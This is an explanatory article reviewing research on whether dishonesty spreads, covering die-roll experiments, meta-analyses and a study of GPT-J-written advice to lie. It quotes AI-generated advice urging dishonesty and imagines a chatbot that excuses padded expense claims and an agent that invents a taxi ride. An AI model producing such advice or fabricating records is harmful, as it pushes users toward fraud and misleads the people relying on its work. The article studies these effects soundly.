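# How Dishonest Behavior Spreads Through AI-Generated Examples and Advice

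## What does it mean for dishonesty to spread, and how is lying measured?

Dishonest behavior means misreporting something, or breaking a known rule, for gain, such as by inflating an expense claim or leaving income off a tax return. Psychologists and economists have long asked whether it spreads, meaning that people who see others cheat become more likely to cheat themselves. AI models raise the question in a new setting, because a chatbot can give someone a reason to lie, and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) can break a rule itself.

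Suppose Ruth, back from a work trip, asks a chatbot whether she may add a taxi ride she never took to her expense claim. The chatbot replies that the company owes her for her unpaid evenings anyway, and that small sums like this even out. She adds the ride. Her coworker Daniel notices that the claim was approved, and the following month he adds a made-up ride to his.

Ruth followed advice, meaning a text that recommends or excuses a course of action to the person who must decide. Daniel copied an example, meaning a dishonest act or a record of one that others can see and copy. He never read the chatbot's answer, so if that answer changed his conduct at all, it did so through Ruth. By influencing people indirectly in this way, one text could affect more people than ever read it. Delegation means having another person or a machine carry out a task on one's behalf. Ruth would have delegated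 if she had given the chatbot her receipts, asked it to prepare the claim and get the total up a bit, and left it to invent the taxi ride.

Experiments on AI-written advice have measured how a text affects a reader like Ruth. Nobody has yet measured, in a human population, how dishonesty that began with an AI output spreads from someone like Ruth to someone like Daniel. People infer that it does from older evidence that people copy one another.

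Contagion is the causal effect of exposure to another's dishonesty on one's own. In this case, it is the difference between what Daniel claimed and what he would have claimed if he had not noticed Ruth's taxi ride, which nobody can observe directly. If he would have padded his claim anyway, perhaps because he and Ruth both know that the accounts department never checks receipts, there was no contagion, even if their claims look alike. Under this definition, Ruth's lie is an effect of advice, and any contagion begins with Daniel.

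Suppose a thousand employees at a thousand firms ask the same chatbot Ruth's question and receive the same excuse. Padded claims rise across the firms through common-source exposure, in which one source influences many people who do not influence one another. On a chart of padded claims, this could look the same as person-to-person spread, but the two respond differently to intervention. If the developer retrains the model so that it no longer offers the excuse, the chatbot stops producing new cases, while Daniel's colleagues can go on copying him.

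Daniel may copy Ruth simply because he has learned that nobody checks. He may also have changed his mind about what is normal. Psychologists separate two beliefs about this. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, such as "most people in this office pad their claims". An injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve of, such as "most people in this office think padding is fine". Ruth's successful claim is evidence for the descriptive belief but weak evidence about approval, since she may have kept quiet out of shame. The chatbot's excuse is mainly relevant to the injunctive belief.

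### The die-roll task

Lies are hard to count because people hide them. The most widely used solution comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). At the end of unrelated experiments, students in Zurich rolled a die in private and were asked to type in the result of their first roll. Reports of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to roll again as often as they liked, so that nobody had to worry about the number left showing on the die.

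In many later versions, the payment equals the number reported, so a six pays the most. If everyone is honest, reports average 3.5 and about one in six is a six. A large group that averages 4.2 almost certainly contains liars, but any single six may still be genuine, so the experimenter can't tell which individuals lied.

A short calculation turns the excess of sixes into a share of liars. Call the share of people who would lie by reporting a six L. These people report a six whatever they roll. Everyone else reports honestly and produces a six one time in six. The observed share of sixes, s, is therefore L + (1 − L)/6, and solving for L gives

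L = (s − 1/6) / (5/6).

In an invented group of 600 people who report 200 sixes, s is 1/3 and L is (1/6)/(5/6), or 20 percent, which makes 120 people. About 20 of them rolled a real six and didn't need to lie, so the number of actual lies is about 100. The other 480 people honestly report the remaining 80 sixes. The 95 percent margin of error for L is about 4.5 percentage points either way with 600 people and about 14 with 60, so a difference between two groups in a small experiment may be due to chance.

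The formula assumes that liars always report a six, but some do not. In the same room, 60 of the honest people could be replaced by people who report a five whenever they roll lower, because a six would look suspicious. The count of sixes would stay at 200 and the formula would still give 20 percent, although 30 percent of the room would now be willing to lie.

Among 389 first-time participants in Zurich, 35 percent claimed the top payoff, compared with about 17 percent expected if everyone reported honestly. Using the formula above, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi put the share of full liars at 22 percent. But 27 percent claimed the second-best payoff, also well above 17, which indicates that some people lied without claiming the maximum. Only 6.4 percent reported the roll that paid nothing. If nobody lies to earn less, at most 39 percent (six times 6.4) were honest whatever they rolled, and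 about 61 percent would have lied about the worst roll. So the same data yield 22 percent or 61 percent, depending on whether "liar" means someone who always claims the maximum or someone who would lie after the worst roll.

Two other Zurich results are relevant to how dishonesty spreads. In one session, 60 people read the instructions and guessed, for money, what others had reported. This directly measures a descriptive norm. Of the 41 newcomers, 12 expected a perfectly honest distribution, but none of the 19 people who had played before did. On average, the experienced players expected 48 percent of people to claim the maximum, while newcomers expected 28 percent. When 111 people took part a second time in a later session, the share claiming one of the two best payoffs rose from 52 to 77 percent.

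The experimenters had not shown these returning students anyone else's lie. A rise in dishonesty over time is therefore weak evidence of contagion unless a comparison group gains the same experience without seeing anyone lie. It is also unclear how general the rise is. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, combined 429 treatments from 90 papers and found that average reports stay flat when people repeat the task up to 60 times within one experiment. The Zurich students, by contrast, had time between sessions to think about the task and perhaps discuss it.

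### Pooled results, and a quarrel over coding

The other common measure is the matrix task. Participants get a set of grids, each holding 12 numbers such as 4.56, and must find the pair in each grid that adds up to 10.00. Time runs out before most people finish. They then count their own correct answers and are paid for each one they claim. The experimenter either compares their claims with the checked scores of a second group or uses a hidden code to match each claim to the participant's worksheet. The hidden code reveals individual false claims, but *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, points out that some people make them by mistake, because they miscount or believe they found a pair when they did not.

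Their 2019 paper is the main meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies, of dishonest behavior. It covers 565 experiments and 44,050 choices, according to its abstract. The experiments used die-roll tasks, matrix tasks, coin-flip tasks (like die rolls but with two outcomes) and games in which one player can send another a false message. In a die-roll task that pays a dollar per point, people claimed $4.24 on average, compared with an honest average of $3.50. That is about 30 percent of the $2.50 that lying could add at most. In the matrix task, people claimed to have solved 17 percent of the grids they had not solved. The estimated share of liars was similar in the two tasks, at 52 percent for dice and 48 percent for matrices, which suggests that people who lie about dice lie by more. For coin flips, the share was 30 percent.

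Gerlach and colleagues urge caution about these averages because they found substantial signs of publication bias (studies with striking results are more likely to be published) and because about 77 percent of the experiments used students.

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticized the meta-analysis more harshly in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their research-methods blog Data Colada. They first pointed out that the paper's own figures and data contain 558 experiments, not 565. Then they looked up studies that the meta-analysis had coded as "everybody lied". In one, participants chose between a game that made cheating impossible and paid up to two euros, and a game that allowed cheating and paid up to one. Hardly anyone would pick the second game except to cheat. The 100 percent lying rate described only the 47 percent of participants who picked that game.

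In another study, 60 people each tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for each tails they reported. Nobody reported zero tails, and the meta-analysis inferred the share of liars only from the number of people who did so. If everyone had been honest, about four people would have reported zero tails, so the estimate for all 60 depended on the absence of about four reports. The critics also found that the meta-analysis had miscoded two conditions in another paper, since some participants in them had reported the lowest possible number.

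Coding choices also lowered the coin-flip figure. One paper had offered people a chocolate for reporting the winning side of a coin, in 16 countries and three variants, and it was entered as 48 separate experiments. Counting it once would raise the figure from 30 to 35 percent. Joe and colleagues objected that the average depends on which studies researchers happened to run, though they did not call the 48 entries an error. A few more studies of Franciscan nuns, for example, would shift the average, since the twelve nuns in one die-roll study showed no sign of lying for gain.

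In a response printed with the post, Gerlach and his coauthors acknowledged that they had miscoded two conditions and included one unsuitable study, and said they had sent the journal a corrected file. With those corrections and stricter rules for small samples, the shares of liars were 50 percent for dice and 30 percent for coins, close to the original figures. They also agreed that the averages describe the experiments researchers have run so far.

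The reply defends the arithmetic reasonably well, but the critics are right that 50 percent is not an established figure for people in general. It seems safe to say that many people lie a little and that participants, on average, forgo about three-quarters of the possible gain, whether the lie is worth a few cents or 50 dollars. The separate collection by Abeler and colleagues shows the same broad pattern. Experiments on contagion don't need a universal rate of lying. They need a difference between two randomly assigned groups that play the same game, one exposed to someone else's dishonesty and the other not.

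### Does lying about dice predict anything else?

To test whether people who lie about a private die roll for a few francs are also more likely to lie on expense claims, several studies have observed the same people in both settings.

Cohn and Maréchal (2015), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, had 162 Swiss pupils toss ten coins in private and keep every coin that landed heads. Teachers separately rated the pupils on disruption, missing homework and absence. Pupils who took all ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations worse on misconduct than those who took five. The paper cites similar links among inmates of a maximum-security prison and among nurses in India, where those who cheated more at dice came to work less. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, ran a die task with 279 public transport passengers in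 Lyon. Full liars were more common among those who could not show a valid ticket. Passengers whom inspectors had just fined reported more honestly than other fare-dodgers, so recent experience also affects the measure.

*Individual cheating in the lab* (Albertazzi, 2021) found less encouraging results using a game that identifies each liar. Participants at the University of Essex picked a color in their heads from a list of 60, then said whether it appeared on three shorter lists. None of the 60 colors was on those lists, so every claimed match was a lie. About 59 percent claimed a match, which earned them money. Days later the same people filled in a form stating how much they were owed for the experiment. Just under 19 percent overclaimed when they could leave the form in a locker, and about 5 percent did when they had to hand it over in person. People who had lied about colors were no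 more likely to overclaim than the others. Results from a die-based game in the same study correlated weakly (0.16) with overclaiming in the locker version. Only a couple of dozen people overclaimed in that version, so neither result is firm.

In the largest test, *What Makes a Tax Evader?* (2020, revised 2025), Bergolo, Leites and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax agency to compare the wages people declared with the wages their employers had reported. They linked the gaps to survey answers and results from paid games, including a dice game, for 6,078 taxpayers. Given one evader and one non-evader, a prediction based on all 24 measures of honesty, generosity and similar traits identified the evader 57.5 percent of the time, little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

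In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) tested 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart, and found strong consistency in most cases across cheating tasks of similar structure. Willingness to tell small, safe, private lies is probably a fairly stable trait that carries over to some kinds of rule-breaking but hardly at all to tax evasion. Laboratory effects of advice or example are therefore good evidence about similar small lies, but we should not assume that effects of the same size would occur in fraud at work. Laboratory tasks could still show what pushes people toward dishonesty, even if they fail to predict which individuals evade tax.

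Coworkers' tax evasion did predict a taxpayer's own evasion in Uruguay. A taxpayer's underreporting correlated at 0.599 with that of current coworkers, and measures of coworkers' evasion picked out the evader about 90 percent of the time. Bergolo and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause, so these results don't show that evasion spread from one coworker to another. Coworkers share an employer, a payroll office and perhaps an accountant, any of which could make their tax returns wrong in the same way without one of them having copied another.

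## Do people cheat more after seeing someone else get away with it?

When Daniel noticed that the company had paid for Ruth's made-up taxi ride, he padded his own claim. Seeing her false claim might instead have reminded him that padding is a kind of theft and led him to fill in his next form more carefully. Or his reaction might have depended on what he thinks of Ruth, since people tend to copy colleagues they identify with and distance themselves from those they don't.

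*Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The experiment was designed to distinguish between three explanations of how one person's cheating might affect another's, each with its own prediction.

Seeing someone get away with cheating could affect other people's behavior by changing their perceived risk. In the standard economic account of crime, people weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught. Seeing a cheat go unpunished lowers their estimate of that chance, so they should cheat more, no matter who the cheat is. Another possible influence is salience, or how strongly something stands out in a person's mind. Seeing someone cheat may make people think about honesty when they are tempted, in which case they should cheat less, again no matter who the cheat is.

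According to the norms explanation, the effect of seeing someone cheat depends on which group the cheat belongs to. Seeing a member of their own group cheat shows people what others like them do (a descriptive norm), so they should cheat more. Seeing a member of a rival group cheat reminds people what their own group disapproves of (an injunctive norm) and makes them want to look different from the outsider, so they should cheat less.

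### Two T-shirts

The first experiment had 141 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each received a worksheet with 20 problems from the matrix task and an envelope holding $10. They had five minutes and earned 50 cents for each problem they solved. Afterwards they kept what they had earned and put the rest in a second envelope. In the control condition, the experimenter counted the correct answers and checked the money. In the shredder condition, the students counted their own correct answers, shredded the worksheet and returned the unearned money with nobody checking, so they could claim whatever they liked.

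Two further conditions added an actor who posed as a participant. About a minute after the start, too soon to have finished, he stood up and announced that he had solved everything. He shredded his worksheet, said that his envelope for unearned money was empty, and asked what to do with it. The experimenter told him he was free to go, and he left with the full $10. In some sessions he wore a plain T-shirt so the others would take him for a fellow student. In others he wore a T-shirt from the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon's neighbor and rival.

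The paper shows the average claims only as bars on a chart. Ariely (2012) later gave three of the numbers in his blog post *Taxes and Cheating*. The other two come from a weaker source, The 7 Circles' *The Honest Truth 4*, which is an investor's notes on Ariely's book about dishonesty.

| Condition | Problems claimed, out of 20 | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|
| Control: experimenter checks the answers | 7 | 0 |
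| Shredder: nobody checks | 12 | 5 |
| Shredder, and an actor in a plain T-shirt cheats | 15 | 8 |
| Shredder, and an actor in a Pittsburgh T-shirt cheats | 9 | 2 |
| Shredder, and an actor asks whether cheating is OK | 10 | 3 |

Of the 37 students who saw the actor cheat in a plain T-shirt, nine copied him exactly and claimed to have solved all 20 problems. Only one of the 28 who saw him in the Pittsburgh T-shirt did so.

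The actor got away with cheating in both T-shirts, so perceived risk predicts more cheating in both conditions, and salience predicts less in both. Only norms predict more in one and less in the other, and Gino and colleagues accepted that explanation. Their argument is sound for the difference between the two T-shirts, but it doesn't rule out risk as a partial cause of the increase, because students who saw the plain T-shirt learned both that people like them cheat and that this experimenter lets it pass.

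The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, with 92 business students. During the instructions, the actor asked aloud, "So, is it OK to cheat?" and the experimenter answered, "You can do whatever you want." The actor then behaved like everyone else, so nobody saw him cheat. Claims were lower than in the plain shredder condition, although the experimenter had strongly implied that cheating would have no consequences. Gino and colleagues took this as evidence that salience also matters, at least when nobody's behavior signals a norm. The students may also have guessed from the exchange that the experiment was about cheating, and felt watched.

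The paper supports the role of salience by citing an earlier study, coauthored by Ariely, in which people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat at all. More than twenty laboratories jointly repeated that experiment in 2018 and found no such effect.

Another weakness is that the experimenters assigned conditions to whole sessions, 12 in the first experiment and 6 in the second. Students in the same room share whatever happens there, including seeing what others do at the shredder. The first experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of 12 rooms than of 141 separate people, and its very small p-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

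### The missing data

Nobody can now check these results against the original records. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's coauthors state who collected and who holds the data for their joint papers. In the entry for this paper, Ariely and Ayal both report that they never had the raw data for either experiment and that no data for reproducing the results are available. Ayal says that Gino took part in collecting the data, and Ariely says he doesn't know whether she did.

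The website exists because of other papers. In 2023 an investigation at Harvard Business School, where Gino then worked, concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, and there is no finding of misconduct against it. Missing data are common for psychology papers of that age and are not evidence of fabrication. But the result comes from so few sessions, and nobody can check it, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone.

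In the same entry on Many Co-Authors, Ayal defends the main finding by listing three studies as conceptual replications, or tests of the same idea by other methods. One is a 1990 littering experiment that inspired the paper and predates it by 19 years. Another, from 2019, varied who could see the participants, whereas the T-shirt experiment varied whom the participants saw. That leaves a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall in which, by Ayal's account, people behaved worse after seeing a member of their own group behave immorally and better after seeing an outsider do so. This matches the T-shirt pattern. However, the group member's influence disappeared when the act was too extreme, and the actor at Carnegie Mellon had cheated as much as possible.

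### A stranger picked by chance

*Conforming with Peers in Honesty and Cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2021) later tested contagion without an actor, in an online experiment with 815 people in the United States and Britain. In each round, participants thought of a number from 0 to 9, the computer then displayed a random one, and anyone who reported a match earned 50 cents. Since only the participant knew the first number, nobody could prove a lie. An honest player would report about two matches in 20 rounds.

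Everyone played two sets of 20 rounds. Between the sets, 329 participants learned how many matches one other randomly chosen person had claimed. The remaining 486 saw nobody's claims. Participants' earnings did not depend on the other person, whom they would never meet.

Each participant saw the claims of a randomly chosen person, so a shared background or a choice of similar friends cannot explain how participants changed their own claims. They raised their claims by about 0.1 for each extra match the other person had claimed. Someone who saw a peer claim all 20 matches would therefore claim about two more than someone who saw a peer claim none. Participants who saw an above-average number raised their claims by 0.66, and those who saw a below-average number cut theirs by 0.28. Claims rose by only 0.13 in the groups that did not see anyone else's claims.

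This is the strongest single piece of evidence that dishonesty is contagious in the strict sense, at least for small private lies told to a computer. Honesty spread too. The effect is modest, though. If each person passes on a tenth of what they see, the influence would fade almost at once along a line of people who each watch only the person before them. A person whom many others watch could still have a noticeable effect.

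Participants guessed the other person's claims before seeing them. The other person turned out to be more honest than expected for 58 percent of participants and less honest for 33 percent. Compared with the control groups, participants made higher claims when the other person was less honest than expected and lower claims when the other person was more honest. The increase was 1.7 times as large as the decrease, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

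Isler and Gächter describe the same pattern in an earlier die-roll experiment by Rauhut (2013). Telling people how much their group had lied had no clear effect overall, but those who had underestimated the lying became more dishonest, and those who had overestimated it became more honest. Because Rauhut gave all participants the same information, the experiment could not establish what caused these changes.

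### Why the average barely moves

If surprises push people in opposite directions, the average may hide their effect. *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) studied this over 20 rounds with 560 participants in Rennes. In a game similar to the die-roll task, participants opened six on-screen boxes hiding the numbers one to six and reported the number in the first box they had opened. They earned more for reporting a higher number. The computer recorded their clicks, so the researchers could identify every lie.

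Participants belonged to fixed groups of five. In some sessions they learned after each round what percentage of the other four had reported honestly, and in others they learned nothing. The information made little difference to the average:

| Pay per round | Lying without information | Lying with information |
|---|---|---|
| €0.10 to €0.60 | 32% | 34% |
| €1 to €6 | 32% | 35% |
| €4 to €24 | 20% | 23% |

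These averages combine two opposite changes. Participants who overestimated how many others lied were less likely to lie when given information, lying 40 percent of the time with it and 48 percent without it. Those who underestimated how many others lied were more likely to lie, at 28 percent with information and 13 percent without it. In the last five rounds, the two groups' lying rates differed by 39 percentage points without information and 6 points with it.

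Le Maux and colleagues explain this with a model in which lying feels less costly the more one believes others lie. The belief is a mixture of news and prior hunch:

belief = α × (share who lied last round) + (1 − α) × hunch.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how seriously people take the news. Without information it is zero. Over many rounds, the model implies that information changes the share of liars by

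α/(1 − α) × (share who lie without information − average hunch).

In the model, information about how many others lie has no average effect if people's guesses are right on average, however wrong individuals are. In Rennes the guesses were nearly right. Participants without information believed that 31.9 percent of the others lied, when 27.9 percent did. With these figures and α at one half, the formula predicts that information should reduce lying by 4 percentage points, but lying rose by 2 or 3. The likely reason is that good and bad news have equally strong effects in the model, while in the experiment the people who had thought too well of others changed about twice as much as those who had thought too badly of them.

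The comparison of over- and underestimators is flawed because nobody assigned people their beliefs, and the information itself changed who counted as an over- or underestimator. The 48 and 40 percent therefore come from different sorts of people. Comparing all participants with and without information avoids this problem. The share who never lied in 20 rounds was 46 percent without information and 31 percent with it, while the share who lied at every opportunity stayed at 10 percent. Information about others therefore mostly led people who would never have lied to lie sometimes.

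### Is the thought of cheating enough?

The main evidence for salience is that the actor's question about cheating seemed to make students more honest. *How Does Unethical Behavior Spread?* (Böhm, Goerg and Wasserka-Zhurakhovska, 2023) independently tests this by separating thinking about other people's dishonesty from learning about it.

The analysis covers 1,182 Americans who watched a video of a ten-sided die landing on 2. Reporting the 2 paid 60 cents, and reporting a 10 paid $3. Before the video, some participants guessed how many people in an earlier group had lied in a different game. That game paid more for saying that a picture had more dots on the right, even when most were plainly on the left. Other participants made the same guess and then learned what four members of that group had done. Because those lies came from another game, participants could not simply copy them.

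These results don't support the salience explanation, which predicts that the guess alone would reduce lying because thinking about cheating makes people more honest. Among women, the guess made no clear difference (17 percent lied without it and 15 percent with it). Among men, lying rose from 14 percent (11 of 80) without the guess to 29 percent (16 of 56) with it, but this difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance and may not hold up.

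Information about how many of the four people had actually lied had a weak effect. Women lied more when more of the four had lied, with a correlation of 0.10. For men the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Böhm and colleagues conclude that gender matters to how dishonesty spreads, but a clear effect in women and an unclear one in men doesn't establish that the two differ. In the published regressions, the gap between the two effects is about as large as its standard error. The paper also cites an experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Piovesan that found the opposite pattern, in which seeing others' dishonesty affected men and a hint that cheating was possible affected women.

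The evidence is firmer for an effect on beliefs. When asked afterwards how others had behaved in the die game, both men and women gave answers that correlated with the information they had received (0.23 and 0.26). Their beliefs about others changed more than their own behavior did. Learning that others lie changes a descriptive norm, the belief about how people usually behave, but most people who come to believe that lying is more common still tell the truth.

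### Similar people, and several of them

Daniel saw a colleague get away with cheating, and in many offices he would see several. Experiments that show people anonymous strangers on a screen may therefore understate the effect at work.

Dimant (2015), in *On Peer Effects*, varied how similar people felt to the person they observed. Students at a German university each started with 15 euros, as did a charity of their choice. They could give to the charity, take from it or leave the split alone. They could then see what one other participant had done and revise their own decision. Everyone had earlier responded to 25 personal statements from a dating website, and Dimant told some of them that they were about to see the more similar, or the less similar, of two possible people. Taking money broke no rule and involved no lie, so the game measures selfishness at a charity's expense, which is related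 to dishonesty but not the same.

Of the 185 people who chose to look, a quarter changed their decision. On average, people left the charity 6.4 percent more after seeing someone give and 17.3 percent less after seeing someone take. Dimant concludes that unethical behavior is more contagious than ethical behavior. But the study had no group that got a second chance without seeing anyone. If people who reconsidered would have left the charity about 5 percent less anyway, the two influences would be equally strong, at about 12 percent each. The difference between seeing giving and seeing taking is evidence of contagion, but testing whether bad examples are stronger would require that comparison group.

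Similarity to the person observed made more difference than what that person did. People who saw a similar participant changed their decisions most, mainly toward taking. In Dimant's regressions, the observed act had no reliable effect except in combination with closeness. Everyone else saw examples from only 18 people, so those people's particular choices may have influenced the results.

In *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior* (Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield and colleagues, 2015), students in Madrid earned money for each page of word-search puzzles they completed, and the researchers promised to announce the most efficient workers in class. In the condition relevant here, students dropped their finished notebook on a pile of similar ones and then reported how many pages they had done. Unknown to the students, their notebooks had one more page than the others on the pile, so the researchers could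 find each one and count the completed pages.

| Who else was in the room | Pages falsely claimed | Students who reported honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.2 | 0% |
| Classmates | 2.2 | 26% |
| Classmates, one of whom finished suspiciously early | 3.2 | 12% |
| Classmates, three of whom finished suspiciously early | 4.1 | 0% |

The presence of classmates nearly halved the lying. When one student finished early, the rise from 2.2 to 3.2 pages was too small to rule out chance. When three finished early, students lied as much as if they had been alone. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues reason that people guard their reputation among those they know, and that this restraint disappears when several of those people seem to be cheating. Participants could only suspect the cheating, because nobody announced an impossible score as the actor at Carnegie Mellon had.

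Each of these conditions had between 20 and 26 students, and those who worked among classmates sat in the same room, so one odd session could have produced any of these figures. Competition is also a plausible cause. Early finishers made the prize for efficiency look harder to win, and some students may have lied to keep up. In a separate condition, close supervision made cheating impossible, but three early finishers still led students to complete fewer pages and make more mistakes, so pressure alone must have affected them.

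### Partners and classmates in pooled studies

Two meta-analyses are relevant, but neither isolates the effect of one person's cheating on another's. One of them, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib et al., 2021), pooled experiments on tasks in which people can cheat together, with about 11,000 participants. In a typical experiment, two players roll dice in private and earn money only if they report the same number. Participants lied more when their partners lied, and they lied more as the tasks went on.

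In these games, a partner's lie is both an example and an incentive. If Ruth reports a six and the pair is paid only when their reports match, Daniel has to report a six to earn anything. The rise in lying over time is also weak evidence of contagion, as it was among the returning students in Zurich. In Rennes, lying rose by 8 to 11 percentage points between the first and last five rounds among people who had learned nothing about anyone else.

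The other meta-analysis, *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022), combined 38 studies of 24,181 students and found a correlation of 0.37 between how much students cheat and how much they think their peers cheat. This means that one measure accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the other, which is a lot for a single factor in this field. The link was stronger in collectivist countries and weaker in religious ones.

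The figure is less precise than it looks. Zhao and colleagues began with 79 estimates and 77,871 participants, then removed 36 estimates as outliers, which excluded more than two-thirds of the participants. Removing the results that disagree most makes the research look more consistent than it is.

The larger problem is that these studies, like the Uruguayan tax data, show only that two things are correlated. Lax exams may explain both, cheats may choose each other as friends, and a student who cheats has a motive to believe that everyone does it. Such a correlation can arise without any exposure. In Rennes, participants who had seen nobody else's choices still lied far more if they overestimated others' lying than if they underestimated it. Surveys of this kind can't separate influence from these other causes in real schools, so other methods are needed.

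### When a bad example works

The effect still holds without the 2009 paper, but it is smaller and depends more on circumstances than the T-shirt figures suggest. The best-supported of these circumstances is what the observer expected beforehand. People lie more when they find that others are less honest than they had assumed. If Daniel has always thought his colleagues were honest, Ruth's taxi ride may change his behavior. It probably has more influence if he feels close to her or if three colleagues do the same, but the evidence on closeness comes from a game that didn't involve lying, and the evidence on the number of people cheating comes from a few classrooms.

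A bad example has no measurable effect when it tells people nothing new. In the online number game, people who had guessed the other person's claims exactly did not change reliably more than the control groups, though only about 30 people had guessed exactly. Some people also seem impossible to influence in either direction. Even with information after every round, almost a third of the participants in Rennes never lied, and a tenth always did.

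Seeing someone cheat can even make people more honest, if they had expected worse. If Daniel believes that everyone in the office invents whole trips, learning that a colleague invented a single taxi ride would reassure him. It is much less certain that an outsider's cheating also makes people more honest. Apart from the 2009 paper, the evidence for this comes mainly from the study by Vives and colleagues. In Dimant's game, by contrast, people also moved toward the behavior of less similar participants. But those participants were fellow students with different interests, not rivals, so that result doesn't settle how people responded to the Pittsburgh T-shirt.

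## Does AI-written advice make people lie more?

Ruth added the false taxi ride to her claim after reading that the lie was fair. She had not seen anyone cheat.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on how AI-written advice affects its readers. It used the die-roll task to compare human advice with advice from GPT-J, an open-source language model from 2021 that is very small by current standards.

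### Eighty pieces of advice

The researchers first recruited 367 people online as advisors. Each wrote at least 50 words of advice for a stranger who would later do the task. The researchers randomly assigned each advisor a side to argue. Some could earn £3 if their reader reported the true roll, and others if their reader reported a six. Advisors were not allowed to mention this bonus, so readers had no reason to lie as a favor to them.

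Leib and colleagues then trained GPT-J further, separately on the honest and dishonest texts, and used it to generate 302 new texts. Two coders checked a random sample of the human and AI texts and kept those that were coherent, gave clear advice, argued for the intended side and followed the writing rules. Of the AI texts, 79 percent passed, compared with 57 percent of the honest human texts and 65 percent of the dishonest ones. From the texts that passed, the researchers drew 80, with 20 each of honest human, dishonest human, honest AI and dishonest AI texts.

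The AI texts in favor of lying are blunt. One reads, "No one will know, and you'll get a higher reward." The argument in another is that reporting the highest number is fair because it takes nothing from anyone. The texts in favor of honesty cite conscience, fairness to other players or the risk of getting caught.

In the second stage, 1,817 other people rolled a die and reported the result. Each point they reported was worth 50 pence, but only one in ten people, picked at random, were paid. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups. One group read no advice, and everyone in the other eight read a single text before reporting. Those eight groups differed in whether the text urged honesty or dishonesty, whether a person or GPT-J had written it, and whether participants were told which.

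### How much more people lied

| Advice | Average report, source not revealed | Share of sixes, source not revealed | Average report, source revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.65% | n/a |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.44% | 4.61 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.91% | 4.59 |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.93% | 4.07 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.28% | 3.88 |

(Three of the averages in the last column follow from the published regression coefficients.)

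Dishonest AI advice raised the average report by 0.61 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.28. Dishonest human advice had almost exactly the same effect. People claimed sixes somewhat more often after human advice than after AI advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The formula from the die-roll task turns the shares of sixes into shares of people who would claim a six whatever they rolled:

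- without advice, (0.2065 − 1/6) / (5/6), or about 5 percent
- after dishonest AI advice, (0.3244 − 1/6) / (5/6), or about 19 percent

Each of these groups had a little over 200 people, so the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The formula also misses a lot of lying here. If 5 percent of people always claimed a six and everyone else was honest, the average report would be 3.62. People without advice reported an average of 3.98, so most of the lies in that group must have been claims of numbers below six.

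Another measure of lying is the share of the possible gain that people took. Without advice they took 19 percent of the 2.5 points that lying could add, and after dishonest AI advice they took 44 percent. The average in the meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues was about 30 percent, so people in this experiment lied less than usual without advice and more than usual after dishonest advice.

The average report rose by 15 percent, from 3.98 to 4.59. Kaye, in *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns*, and the news site TechRound both wrote that people became 15 percent more likely to lie. That understates the effect, because most of the average comes from honest rolls. Even if advice turned a perfectly honest group into one where everybody claimed a six, the average report would rise by only 71 percent. Over-reporting, measured from the honest average of 3.5, more than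 doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09 points, and the estimated share of people who always claim a six almost quadrupled.

Some evidence suggests that the result doesn't depend on paying advisors specifically for sixes. In four other groups, with 793 people, the advice came from advisors who earned whatever their reader earned, or from GPT-J after training on those advisors' texts. This time the researchers kept texts that urged honesty as well as texts that urged dishonesty. Of the 20 AI texts they used, 11 urged dishonesty. If those 11 had the usual effect and the other nine had none, reports should have risen by about 0.34 points. They rose by 0.27 when the instructions did not reveal the source, which was not quite statistically significant, and by 0.58 when the instructions revealed it.

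Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the size and significance of the main results, including under alternative statistical methods. This rules out simple calculation errors but can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

### Does it help to know that a machine wrote it?

Policymakers often propose that AI systems should have to identify themselves, and the European Union's AI Act requires this of chatbots. Many people say in surveys that they distrust moral advice from machines. If they do, a label might make the advice less influential. But a reader might take a model's advice more seriously than one stranger's, because they think a model trained on millions of pages reflects what most people believe.

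Knowing that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no measurable difference. People who knew reported 4.61 on average, and those who did not know reported 4.59. The margin of error is about 0.27 points, so labeling the advice as AI-written could have removed up to about 40 percent of its effect without the experiment detecting it.

The experiment also only compared people who knew that an AI had written the text with people who knew that it might have. Leib and colleagues told the groups without a label that there was a 50 percent chance that an AI had written the text, because people would otherwise have assumed a human author. A label might matter more to someone who had thought a colleague wrote the text.

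Readers could not tell whether a person or GPT-J had written the text. Offered a bonus for guessing correctly, 401 of 803 did so, about the number expected by chance. They guessed "AI" about 57 percent of the time for both human and GPT-J text.

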